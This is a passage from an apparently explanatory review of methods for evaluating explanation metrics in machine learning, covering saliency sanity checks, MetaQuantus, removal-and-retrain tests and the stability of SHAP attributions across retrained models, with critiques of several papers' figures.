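Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the same statistic to metrics that leave every pixel in place. They put four photographs together in a two-by-two mosaic, two of them from the class to explain and two from other classes. A good explanation of "tabby" should put its positive attribution on the cats. Their simplest metric, precision, is the share that lands there:

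$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{positive attribution on images of the target class}}{\text{all positive attribution}}$$

If an explanation puts 60 units of attribution on the two cats and 20 on two sports cars, precision is 60/80 = 0.75. Random attribution would score about 0.5. Some explainers also produce negative attributions, which should fall on the other photographs. Measuring whether they do gives further metrics, such as specificity.

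Agreement was much higher than on CIFAR-10. For the image network ResNet50, alpha for precision reached 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. For another network, VGG11, alpha stayed below 0.6, so a metric's reliability depends partly on the model.

These figures can't show that mosaics are better than removal, because the explainers, networks and photographs also differed. One of the explainers, B-cos, only works on networks built specially for it. It did well on precision in every dataset, and an explainer that consistently ranks high raises alpha, just as one that consistently ranks low does.

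Precision and specificity also gave different rankings. B-cos scored well on precision but close to zero on specificity, because it produces hardly any negative attributions. Agreement can also be high when an explanation is worthless. Fresz and colleagues point out that an explainer could get perfect scores by highlighting a single pixel in the right photograph.

A low score can result from a flaw in the network rather than in the explainer, so Fresz and colleagues considered the scores together with the network's accuracy. Precision dropped on mosaics of two similar mountain dog breeds, which they expected the networks to confuse, and several explainers failed on the same mosaics.

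### MetaQuantus: small changes and disruptive ones

Agreement between images is only one kind of consistency. MetaQuantus, the procedure of Hedström and colleagues, tests another in four steps:

1. The evaluator adds noise to the input or multiplies the model's weights by random numbers. A small change must leave the predicted class as it was, and a disruptive change must alter it. For images, small noise might be at most 0.001 per pixel value, and disruptive noise anything up to 1.
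2. The explainer runs again on the changed input or model, and the metric scores the new explanation. The evaluator repeats this several times.
3. The evaluator compares the new scores with the old ones in four ways, set out in the table below.
4. The average of the four results is the combined score, from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| | After a small change | After a disruptive change |
|---|---|---|
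| Distribution of scores | Average p-value | 1 minus the average p-value |
| Order of scores | Share of explainers that keep their rank | Share of scores that get worse |

The p-value comes from a statistical test of whether the scores have shifted, and it is close to 0 when they move consistently in one direction. In one of its two ImageNet tests, for example, a removal-curve metric called pixel-flipping got 0.515 and 0.719 after small changes and 1.000 and 0.863 after disruptive ones, for a combined score of 0.774.

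Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics in this way. Each score below is for ImageNet and averages the results of two tests, one that changes the input and one that changes the model.

| Metric | What it measures | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | Fall in the model's output as pixels go, most important first | 0.698 |
| Model parameter randomisation | Change in the explanation when the weights become random | 0.697 |
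| Sparseness | How few pixels hold most of the attribution | 0.636 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Change in the explanation relative to a small change in the input | 0.615 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Largest change in the explanation after a small change in the input | 0.610 |
| Random logit | Difference from the explanation for another class | 0.604 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | Share of attribution inside the object's outline | 0.580 |
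| Complexity | Entropy of the attribution | 0.562 |
| Pointing game | Whether the top pixel is inside the outline | 0.537 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Match between attributions and falls in the model's output | 0.480 |

For comparison, a program that returned random scores would average (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.33 + 0.5)/4, or about 0.46, across the four criteria. With no real shift in the scores, p-values average 0.5, so the program would get about 0.5 on both distribution criteria. The ImageNet test compared three explainers, so each would keep its rank a third of the time by chance, which gives 0.33. Half of the scores would get worse after a disruptive change, which gives the last 0.5.

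Faithfulness correlation scored 0.480 ± 0.080, hardly distinguishable from random scores. After small changes, the explainers kept their ranks in 34 percent of cases in one test and 33 percent in the other, the same as chance. Hedström and colleagues suggest that faithfulness metrics are too sensitive to their settings. The metric's random sampling of pixel sets may also contribute.

The same calculation shows that 1 is not a realistic target. A metric whose scores only vary randomly after a small change gets about 0.5 on the p-value, and most of the ten metrics did. Complexity got only about 0.2, although the explainers always kept their ranks. The small changes seem to have shifted its scores in a consistent direction, but by too little to affect the ranking. A shift like this lowers the p-value even if it makes no practical difference.

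The two metrics that use an object's outline had a different weakness. Disruptive changes often did not lower their scores, and in one test the pointing-game score got worse in only 2.6 percent of cases. This is possibly because the outlines in ImageNet are large, so even scattered attribution often lands inside them. The metrics reacted more on a dataset with smaller outlines.

Hedström and colleagues call a metric's response to disruptive changes "adversary reactivity", but these changes are random noise, not deliberate attempts to exploit a weakness in the metric. A metric could therefore do well in MetaQuantus and still be easy for a determined person to manipulate.

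Scores also won't necessarily get worse after the disruption, because the explainer runs again on the scrambled model and may explain it faithfully. In one test, disruption clearly changed the maximum sensitivity scores but made them worse in only 2.3 percent of cases. Perhaps the metric failed, or perhaps explanations of the scrambled model were more stable. MetaQuantus can't show which is true, because nobody knows how stable those explanations should have been.

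### Explanations of known quality

In *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) avoided this difficulty by building two cases where they believed they knew the right score. They tested maximum sensitivity, which takes the largest change in the explanation, and average sensitivity, which takes the mean change. Lower scores are better on both.

In the perfect-explanation test, the model was a decision tree that predicted a number from synthetic images of squares, crosses and circles. People can read a decision tree directly, so the explanation was the pixels the tree checked to reach its prediction, weighted by how much each check helped. Maximum sensitivity and average sensitivity both returned 0.000, as expected. In the random-output test, Gaussian noise replaced the explanation and a random number replaced the prediction. The expected score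 was 1.0, but maximum sensitivity returned 0.011 and average sensitivity 0.010, scores that indicate almost perfect stability.

A program that always returned zero would also have passed the perfect-explanation test, so the random-output test was more informative, but its result is hard to interpret. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame the metrics' definition, which they say counts only altered inputs whose predictions stay close to the original prediction. But their printed formula limits the distance between the inputs and doesn't include the predictions.

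The formula doesn't have an upper limit of 1 either. Two independent draws of standard Gaussian noise over *d* pixels differ by about √(2*d*), which is about 14 for a 100-pixel image. To get 0.011, the code must have either rescaled something or reused the same noise for different altered inputs. The test therefore shows that something was wrong with the scores, but the cause may be the software or the set-up rather than the metric's definition.

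The perfect-explanation test assumes that small changes to an image leave the correct explanation unchanged. If a small change to a pixel sends the image down another branch of the tree, the correct explanation changes too, and a correct metric should report more than zero. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues accept that passing such simple tests doesn't show that a metric will work on real models.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) also uses known answers, in this case to test metrics for explanations that language models write in words. It builds on diagnosticity, Chan and colleagues' measure of how often a metric gives the higher score to the faithful explanation in a pair. A metric that chose at random would get 0.5. In the paper's example, a model answers "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a researcher, because it represents her as a singer. An explanation that mentions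 her singing is faithful, and one that cites her album sales is not.

To know which explanation is faithful, researchers have to know why the model gave its answer. The paper edits the model to gain some control over which fact the answer depends on. The test is only as reliable as the edit, because if the model still reaches its answer in the old way, the test may penalize a metric for a correct score.

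### Should an explanation change when the weights are random?

The model parameter randomisation test in the MetaQuantus table began as a test of explainers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a network's weights hold everything it has learned, so if an explanation stays the same after the weights are replaced with random numbers, it can't be showing what the network learned.

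One test randomised a network's layers one after another, starting from the output, and compared each new explanation with the original. A companion test trained a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network could only memorise the labels, so an explanation that reflected a real link between images and labels should have differed between the two networks.

The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which works like the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues note that this agrees with an earlier theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which found that guided backpropagation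 partly reconstructs the input image.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. Suppose the attributions for three pixels change from 3, −2 and 1 to −3, 2 and −1. The rank correlation is 1 if the evaluator ignores the signs and −1 if the evaluator keeps them. In the experiments, the maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The correlation without signs stayed high, but the correlation with signs dropped to zero almost at once.

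The choice of correlation still matters in recent work. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same layer-by-layer test to a new image classifier and finds that the maps are more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation, so a pass mark set for one would not suit the other.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task had distorted the results. Each picture in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. The correct explanation for a trained network highlights the digit, but an untrained network may also respond to it because nothing else is there. The two maps can then look alike even if the explainer has no fault.

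In statistical terms the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. Their remedy is to average over several tasks *t*:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here *S(x; M)* is the explanation of image *x* for model *M*, *M*ₜ is a network trained on task *t*, and *M′* is a network with random weights. The last term is the probability that an image like *x* comes from task *t*. The original test used only ordinary tasks, where a difference is most likely to be missed.

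Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks where the right explanation was known and should differ from a random network's. In one, a network learned to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to identify the shape. They also paired photographs so that only one of the two determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, since its maps clearly differed between trained and random networks and highlighted the right object for the trained ones. The plain gradient also passed.

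This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether, but the original finding still holds. The plain gradient changed on the same ordinary images where guided backpropagation stayed the same, so the task can't be the whole cause. Someone debugging an ordinary photograph classifier still has reason to distrust an explainer whose maps stay the same when the network's weights are randomized.

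Hedström and colleagues cite three groups besides Yona and Greenfeld that have found confounders. One is Binder and colleagues, whose 2022 paper criticises randomising from the output layer down. The test's good MetaQuantus score of 0.697 doesn't refute these criticisms, because a confounded test can give very consistent results.

Yona and Greenfeld still accept that nobody should use an explainer to debug a model if the explainer's output doesn't depend on the model. They think this minimum requirement may be too weak to separate the explainers people actually use. An explainer that returned new random numbers every time would easily pass a test of it, since its maps would always change. Failure on one task is a good reason to try an explainer on a task with a known answer before rejecting it. The amount of change in the maps is not a sound basis for ranking the explainers that pass.

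### What retraining fixes, and what it breaks

Off-manifold inputs are a more basic problem for removal metrics. *Faithful to Whom?* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives an example from film reviews. A classifier was 99.1 percent confident that the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" was positive. The explanation ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest, and replacing all three with a marker for unknown words lowered the confidence to 71.7 percent. Replacing "the" and "and" as well raised it to 94.8 percent.

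Comprehensiveness is 0.274 after removing three words but only 0.043 after removing five, although the explanation is the same. The score falls because the model's probability for its original prediction rises again when the last two words are removed. This rise is better explained as erratic behaviour on text that hardly resembles a review than as a response to evidence, because those two words give no information about the film.

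Crothers and colleagues checked this by comparing the networks' internal representations of masked and ordinary texts. In a dataset of short film reviews, masking just two important words moved a text well outside the region that real reviews occupied. Masking a word moved longer online comments less, but more words had to be masked before the prediction changed. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) criticizes the usual removal metrics for not testing whether the inputs they create are unlike the training data. Tomsett and colleagues note that nobody can tell in advance which replacement will keep an image close to real data, so an evaluator cannot simply pick a safer one. Hsia and colleagues' film-review wrapper deliberately exploited this difference between altered and real inputs.

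RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), a procedure by Hooker and colleagues, retrains the network on damaged inputs so that they resemble its training data. As Tomsett and colleagues describe it, the evaluator runs the explainer on every training image, replaces the pixels it ranks as most important, and trains a new network from the same starting weights on the altered images. If the explainer found the pixels that matter, the new network should be much less accurate than the old one.

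But the new classifier can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. Suppose every positive review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and the original classifier uses only "superb". A faithful explanation highlights "superb". After the evaluator deletes that word everywhere, the new classifier learns to use "wonderful" and is as accurate as the original. ROAR then gives the faithful explanation a bad score. An explainer that highlighted both words would score better, even though "wonderful" never affected the original classifier.

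The shape of the removed region can also reveal the correct class. If an explainer highlights the strokes of a handwritten 7 and the evaluator replaces them with grey, the grey area still forms a 7. The new network can classify the image from that shape, so its accuracy stays high even though the explainer found exactly the right pixels.

ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label remains in the data after the removal. This helps show which parts of an image are informative in general, but it is the wrong measure for auditing a particular classifier. ROAR also gives the explainer a single score over a whole dataset, so it doesn't show whether the explanation of one loan refusal or diagnosis is faithful. And it requires training a new network for each amount of removal.

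### Comparing scores between models

Some researchers have used removal metrics to compare models rather than explainers, on the theory that a model with higher scores is easier to interpret. Crothers and colleagues tested this on BERT and RoBERTa, two closely related language models, each trained as a classifier on four datasets. They used Integrated Gradients as the explainer throughout. To compute their metric, fidelity, they masked the words in each text, starting with the most important, until the predicted class changed. Fidelity is 1 minus the share of words masked by then, averaged over the texts, so higher is better. A text scores zero if its predicted class never changes.

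| Dataset | F1, BERT | F1, RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa | Class never changed, BERT | Class never changed, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.910 | 0.920 | 0.491 | 0.455 | 35% | 35.5% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 0.903 | 0.907 | 0.304 | 0.118 | 9% | 86% |
| Comments on news sites | 0.836 | 0.830 | 0.103 | 0.050 | 88% | 94% |
| Tweets on climate change | 0.650 | 0.746 | 0.678 | 0.722 | 5.5% | 14% |

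On the Wikipedia comments, the two models were almost equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity was more than twice RoBERTa's. The last two columns show that RoBERTa's prediction never changed on 86 percent of the comments, however many words were masked. Each of those comments scored zero, which probably explains the gap. An earlier study of other classifiers had suggested instead that RoBERTa is harder to explain.

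The comparison reverses for the comments on which the class did change. If both sets of figures come from the same comments, an average of only about 16 percent of the words had to be removed to change RoBERTa's classification, against about 67 percent for BERT. Fidelity on those comments alone would be about 0.84 for RoBERTa and 0.33 for BERT.

About 91 percent of the comments in this dataset are not toxic. Masking words in a harmless comment doesn't make it toxic, so a sensible classifier should keep its answer, as RoBERTa mostly did. BERT changed its answer on nearly all the comments, so it must have called many heavily masked harmless comments toxic. The gap in fidelity seems to come largely from how each model classifies a text with hardly any words left. Crothers and colleagues argue that RoBERTa's low score may be a sign of robustness.

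They also retrained the classifiers on adversarial examples, which are texts altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. This had no consistent effect on how faithful the explanations were across 32 retrained models, although earlier small experiments had suggested it would make them more faithful. For BERT on the news-site comments, fidelity on ordinary texts rose from 0.103 to 0.805 after training against one kind of attack and to 0.321 with another. On the film reviews, training against the same two attacks changed fidelity by no more than about 0.01.

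Crothers and colleagues conclude that these metrics can compare explanations of the same model but are generally unsuitable for comparing the interpretability of different models. Even for a single model, the evaluator should report how often the predicted class never changes. When RoBERTa classified Wikipedia comments, 86 percent of the texts scored zero with Integrated Gradients. If other explainers also score zero on those texts, the metric can distinguish between explainers only on the remaining 14 percent.

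## Do explanations stay the same when a model is retrained on the same data?

A network's explanations may differ after it is retrained on the same data, even though retraining seems a much smaller change than replacing BERT with RoBERTa. A new random seed gives the network different starting weights and a different order of training examples, so it may end up using different evidence to reach nearly the same predictions.

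### Two models, two correct explanations

Suppose a lender scores applicants on their income, *a*, and the income tax they paid, *b*. Both are normally distributed, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.99. One training run produces *f*₁ = *a*, and a second run with another seed produces *f*₂ = *b*. An applicant with *a* = 2.0 and *b* = 1.9 scores 2.0 under *f*₁ and 1.9 under *f*₂. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0, the two models agree on about 95.5 percent of applicants.

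SHAP, with the average applicant as its baseline, gives 2.0 to income and 0 to tax for the first model. For the second model, it gives 0 to income and 1.9 to tax. Both attributions are faithful, because the first model uses only income and the second uses only tax. An explainer that returned the same attribution for both models would be wrong about at least one of them.

Some people want an explanation of the data rather than of one model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues named for this choice, *True to the model or true to the data?* An explanation that is true to the model describes what the model computes. One that is true to the data describes which features carry information about the outcome, whichever of them the model uses. A lender writing a refusal letter needs the first kind, and a biologist looking for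 genes linked to a disease needs the second.

SHAP moves towards the second kind if it fills in missing features with realistic values instead of a fixed baseline. When tax is known to be 1.9, for instance, the expected income is 0.99 × 1.9 = 1.88. The same applicant then gets these attributions:

| | Income, average baseline | Tax, average baseline | Income, filled in from tax | Tax, filled in from income |
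|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, *f*₁ = *a* | 2.0 | 0 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Second model, *f*₂ = *b* | 0 | 1.9 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The last two columns hardly change between the models. The drawback is that tax gets 0.94 in a model that ignores it, so changing only an applicant's tax figure would not change the score. The ranking of the features can also differ between the models. Over all applicants, the average size of the attribution is 0.41 for income and 0.39 for tax in the first model, and 0.39 for income and 0.41 for tax in the second.

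The two models belong to what statisticians call a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. It contains every model that performs about as well as the best one:

$$\{f\in F:\; L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

Here *F* is the class of models under consideration, *L* is the error on the task, *f*\* is the model with the lowest error and *ε* is the acceptable extra error. Retraining produces another model whose error is within *ε* of the lowest, more or less at random.

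Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn the example into a theorem about rankings of features by overall importance. If one good model relies more on income and another relies more on tax, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features without ties. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and tax first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking can't rank the two features as tied.

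The proof is short and hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how often the situation arises. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68 percent. They consider this a lower bound because the survey had limited statistical power. In their credit example, income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation between 0.7 and 0.85, and across 20 retrained models, SHAP can rank each as the main factor about half the time.

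The type of model matters as well. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another. When two features are correlated, the one used in the first split captures most of the information they share, so later trees gain little from splitting on the other. Under simplifying assumptions, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − *ρ*²) between the two features' importance, where *ρ* is their correlation. The ratio is about 2 when *ρ* is 0.7 and about 50 when it is 0.99, although they had to adjust the formula to fit their experiments. In random forests, where the trees don't build on each other, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

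### Separating the causes of variation

An explanation can change after retraining because SHAP drew a different random sample, even if the model still relies on the same features. Hwang and colleagues give an example in which a neural network trained on German credit data rejects a loan applicant with high confidence. In one run of SHAP, the three main features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration. In another run on the same model, they were savings, the state of the applicant's checking account and credit history.

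To separate the causes, an evaluator can set aside some inputs that no model will train on, and explain the same inputs at every stage:

1. Train one model and run the explainer on it several times with different random draws. The differences are repeat-run variation.
2. Retrain the model on the same data with different seeds, and explain each new model with a fresh random draw.
3. Retrain on different random splits of the data, again with new seeds and new draws.
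4. Check how far the predictions on these inputs changed, and compare the variation in the explanations from the three stages.

Each stage includes the variation of the one before. Suppose the attribution for one applicant's income has a standard deviation of 0.03 across repeat runs, 0.05 across seeds and 0.13 across data splits. If the sources are independent, their variances add, so the evaluator can isolate each source by subtracting the previous stage's variance. The seeds alone contribute √(0.05² − 0.03²) = 0.04, and the splits √(0.13² − 0.05²) = 0.12. Drawing more samples in SHAP would remove at most the 0.03 from repeat runs, because the rest comes from the models.

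Hwang and colleagues compared the first two sources on four tabular datasets, using five kinds of model and five runs for each source. When they varied the training seed, they kept the explainer's random setting fixed. On the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did. On the two large ones, with about 45,000 rows each, rerunning the explainer changed them more. This makes sense because models trained on more data tend to differ less, while SHAP filled in missing features from only 100 rows whatever the size of the dataset. The two sources weren't perfectly separated, since the software didn't let the researchers control every random choice inside SHAP.

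Training settings can also change explanations, and their effect can be mistaken for randomness. *EvoXplain* (2025) reports more than one pattern of attributions for logistic regression on a breast cancer dataset. The strength of regularisation, a setting that penalises large coefficients, determined which pattern appeared. The random seed should hardly matter in this case, because training a logistic regression is a convex problem, with no inferior solutions to get stuck in. An evaluator who changes a setting like regularisation strength between runs is no longer measuring the effect of retraining.

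### Measuring how similar two explanations are

The comparison also needs a measure of similarity, and the choice can decide the result. Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order of the features. With *n* features, and *d*ᵢ for the difference between feature *i*'s two ranks,

$$\rho_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Top-*k* overlap looks only at the *k* most important features. Its usual form is the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

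$$J_k=\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{|A_k\cup B_k|}$$

If two top-three lists share two features, the index is 2/4 = 0.5, because the lists contain four different features between them.

The two measures can give opposite verdicts on a model with 20 features:

| Change after retraining | Rank correlation | Top-3 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Features 1, 2 and 3 swap places with features 4, 5 and 6 | 0.96 | 0 |
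| Features 1, 2 and 3 stay, and the other 17 reverse their order | −0.23 | 1 |

A lender whose refusal letters give applicants three reasons should worry about the first change, even though a rank correlation of 0.96 looks excellent. The second change wouldn't affect the letter, and it may only reorder features whose attributions are all close to zero.

A third option is Euclidean distance, which uses the sizes of the attributions, so it stays small when features with nearly equal attributions trade places. Hwang and colleagues found this on Give Me Some Credit, one of their large datasets. They counted two runs as disagreeing if the distance between them exceeded a threshold based on randomly generated attributions or rankings. The share of disagreements rounded to 0 percent with Euclidean distance but ranged from 10 to 65 percent with top-3 overlap, depending on the model and the sampling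 method. The two measures had different thresholds, so the gap between these percentages is partly due to how the researchers set them.

A simpler measure on the same dataset, which doesn't use the thresholds, is how often the most important feature for an applicant differs between two runs. For one neural network, it differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons. Some confident predictions had less stable feature rankings than uncertain ones.

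### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, turn stability into a family of scores called the Explanation Reliability Index. Other members of the family cover noise in the input, redundant features and changes over time. The part for changes in the model, ERI-M, takes a series of *K* models, which may be successive checkpoints (copies saved during training) or the results of retraining with different seeds. It averages the distance *d* between one model's attribution and the next, and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1:

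$$\Delta_M(x)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} d\big(\Phi_k(x),\Phi_{k+1}(x)\big) \qquad \text{ERI-M}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta_M(x)}$$

where Φₖ(*x*) is the attribution for input *x* under model *k*. If four checkpoints are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 apart, the average drift is 0.2 and the score is 1/1.2 = 0.83.

Comparing only neighbouring models suits checkpoints, which have a natural order, but not retrained models, which have none. Suppose models A and B have identical attributions, and C is at a distance of 1 from both. In the order A, B, C the drift is 0.5 and the score is 0.67. In the order A, C, B the drift is 1 and the score is 0.50. Averaging over all pairs would stop the score from depending on the order.

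Sengupta and colleagues used checkpoints, so their results describe how explanations settle during training rather than how they change when a model is retrained from scratch. The table gives the drift on brain recordings (EEG), smartphone data on physical activity, and Norwegian electricity demand, with lower values being better. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the model's performance drops.

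| Explainer | EEG | Activity | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.682 | 0.323 | 0.931 |
| SHAP | 0.841 | −0.289 | 0.559 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.968 | 0.782 | 0.925 |
| Permutation importance | 0.832 | 0.833 | 0.930 |
| Random numbers | 0.602 | 0.431 | 0.444 |
| MCIR | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

These figures can't support a ranking of the explainers. SHAP's drift on the activity data is negative, but an average of distances can't be negative, so the code must have computed something other than the printed formula. Random numbers drifted less than all four standard explainers on two of the three datasets, although explanations unconnected to the model ought to be among the least stable. MCIR, the only explainer with a perfect result, is the team's own earlier method, and they note that its drift is zero by construction.

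Two smaller tests gave more plausible results. On a synthetic problem, Integrated Gradients scored 0.98 on ERI-M and random numbers scored 0.68. On a CIFAR-10 image classifier, Integrated Gradients scored 0.987.

Even perfect software would leave a more basic problem. As with maximum sensitivity, an explainer that always returns the same map gets the best possible score, which here is 1. In the lender's example, the faithful attributions are (2.0, 0) and (0, 1.9), which are 2.76 apart, so faithful SHAP scores 1/3.76 = 0.27. A program that always printed "income 1, tax 1" would score 1.

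Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this and tested a constant explainer alongside gradient × input. They used each one to select features for a second model and measured how much of the variation in the outcome that model predicted. It predicted 87 percent with the features selected by gradient × input and none with those selected by the constant explainer. Yet the constant explainer had a perfect score for stability over time, while gradient × input scored 0.21.

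A stability score should therefore be paired with a test of whether the explanation depends on the model. The randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues could serve this purpose. The lender could also train one model without the tax column and another without the income column, and then explain both as functions of the two features. The explanation must credit income for the first model and tax for the second, because each model can use only one of them. If an explainer passes this test and still gives similar attributions for two ordinary training runs, its stability is valuable.

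Low variation between repeated runs can mislead in a similar way. Hwang and colleagues replaced SHAP's random background rows with a summary of the data made by K-means clustering. The explanations became much more consistent from run to run, but the summary had changed the quantity that SHAP was estimating. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations made with the summary were three to eight times further than those made with random rows from a reference that used the full training data. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from the reference by more than the threshold in 89 percent of cases with the summary, compared with 6 percent with random rows.

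### How much explanations change in practice

The broadest evidence comes from *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025). It studied global interpretations, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset rather than a single prediction. The 25 tabular datasets ranged from bike rentals to gene activity in tumours. For feature importance, the paper compared 14 methods, including the coefficients of linear models, the importance scores built into tree models, and SHAP-style values and Integrated Gradients summed over the training data. It repeated each analysis on 100 random splits into training and test data and compared the top-ranked features.

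The rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions. On one genetic dataset, permutation importance with a random forest scored above 0.9 out of 1 for stability, while every other method scored below 0.3. No method was the most stable on every dataset. On most datasets, the more accurate methods were no more stable than the rest, and a given method was no more stable on the datasets where it was more accurate.

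Gan and colleagues also added random noise to the data, but only for clustering and dimension reduction, where the interpretation is a grouping or a map of the data points. In dimension reduction, the noise often changed the list of each point's nearest neighbours. Their conclusions about feature importance are based only on the data splits.

A new split changes the training data and often the random draws too, so this design measures all the sources of variation together. Some of the methods still help identify the cause. For example, a linear model's coefficients are read directly from the model, without an explainer that could add sampling error, so if they change between splits, the model itself has changed.

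The scores are also hard to compare between datasets because the score expected by chance depends on the number of features. One of the measures, average overlap, takes the share of features that two rankings have in common at each depth from 1 to *k* and averages these shares. Two random rankings of *p* features would score (*k* + 1)/(2*p*) on average. For the top 10 features, that is 0.42 on the bike data, which has 13 features, and 0.0004 on the tumour data, which has 13,244. A score of 0.4 would therefore be no better than chance on the bike data but far above chance on the tumour data.

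Studies that vary only the training seed have found both stable and unstable explanations. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) applied SHAP to networks trained on several kinds of molecular data. The molecules' importance ranks varied more between runs than expected, and some molecules near the top in most runs occasionally dropped to the bottom. However, the top features from different runs were about equally useful when passed to a simpler model, as one would expect if many molecules carry the same information and each network relies on different ones.

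*Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (2025) starts from recent findings that the relevance scores of words in language models also depend on the randomness in training. The type of model can matter more than the random seed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses SHAP throughout to compare models that make the same predictions, and attributes the remaining differences in their explanations to the type of model.

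*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reports a more reassuring result. It divides images into regions and correlates the regions' attributions between different models. Most of these correlations remained highly stable when the researchers retrained two image networks, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, with new seeds. The correlations summarize attributions across regions and images, so they can stay stable even when the maps for single images vary. The result therefore doesn't contradict the others, and it suggests that conclusions about broad regions are more stable under retraining than conclusions about individual features.

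### When the ranking depends on the explainer

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that calling one model more stable than another because its explanations change less means little without naming the explainer. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis. For the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), they trained only the final part of each network, and then they let more layers change. They compared the explanations at epoch 8 with those at epoch 19, using only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs.

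Two related explainers, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, produced the heatmaps. The main measure of stability was overlap, the Jaccard index of the areas highlighted at the two epochs. A second measure, pattern correlation, compared the brightness of the two maps pixel by pixel. Higher values on both measures mean more stable explanations.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
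|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

The most stable network, measured by overlap, is InceptionV3 with LayerCAM but DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. InceptionV3's overlap on COVID-19 images falls from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. Only the top two places in the ranking change, and ResNet50V2 is last with both explainers, although Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal.

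The study's table contains a bigger reversal that the text doesn't discuss. With either explainer, pattern correlation ranks the three networks in the opposite order to overlap. ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap and the highest correlation. One possible reason is that overlap favours maps that highlight a large area. Two unrelated maps that each cover 80 percent of the image would overlap by 0.64/0.96 = 0.67 on average, and the study counted every pixel above a fairly low cut-off as highlighted. Stability here depends on the similarity measure at least as much as on the explainer.

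The networks improved between the two epochs, so some of the change in the maps may faithfully reflect changes in the networks. The experiment also followed a single training run instead of comparing retrained models. Elangovan and Ting describe the three networks' performance as equivalent and recommend DenseNet201 for uses where explanations matter, since its overlap barely depends on the explainer. But DenseNet201 classified 93.6 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 97.3 percent for the other two, and a hospital might care more about that difference than about how much the overlap depends on the explainer.

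Elangovan and Ting's main argument doesn't need all of this evidence. They accept that LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ can be expected to disagree because they measure different things, but argue that a result from one explainer therefore can't support a general claim about the model. They want papers that make such claims to report at least two explainers of different kinds, and they want regulators to require makers of medical devices to name the explainer they used. Given their evidence, makers should also have to name the similarity measure.

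### Averaging over many good models

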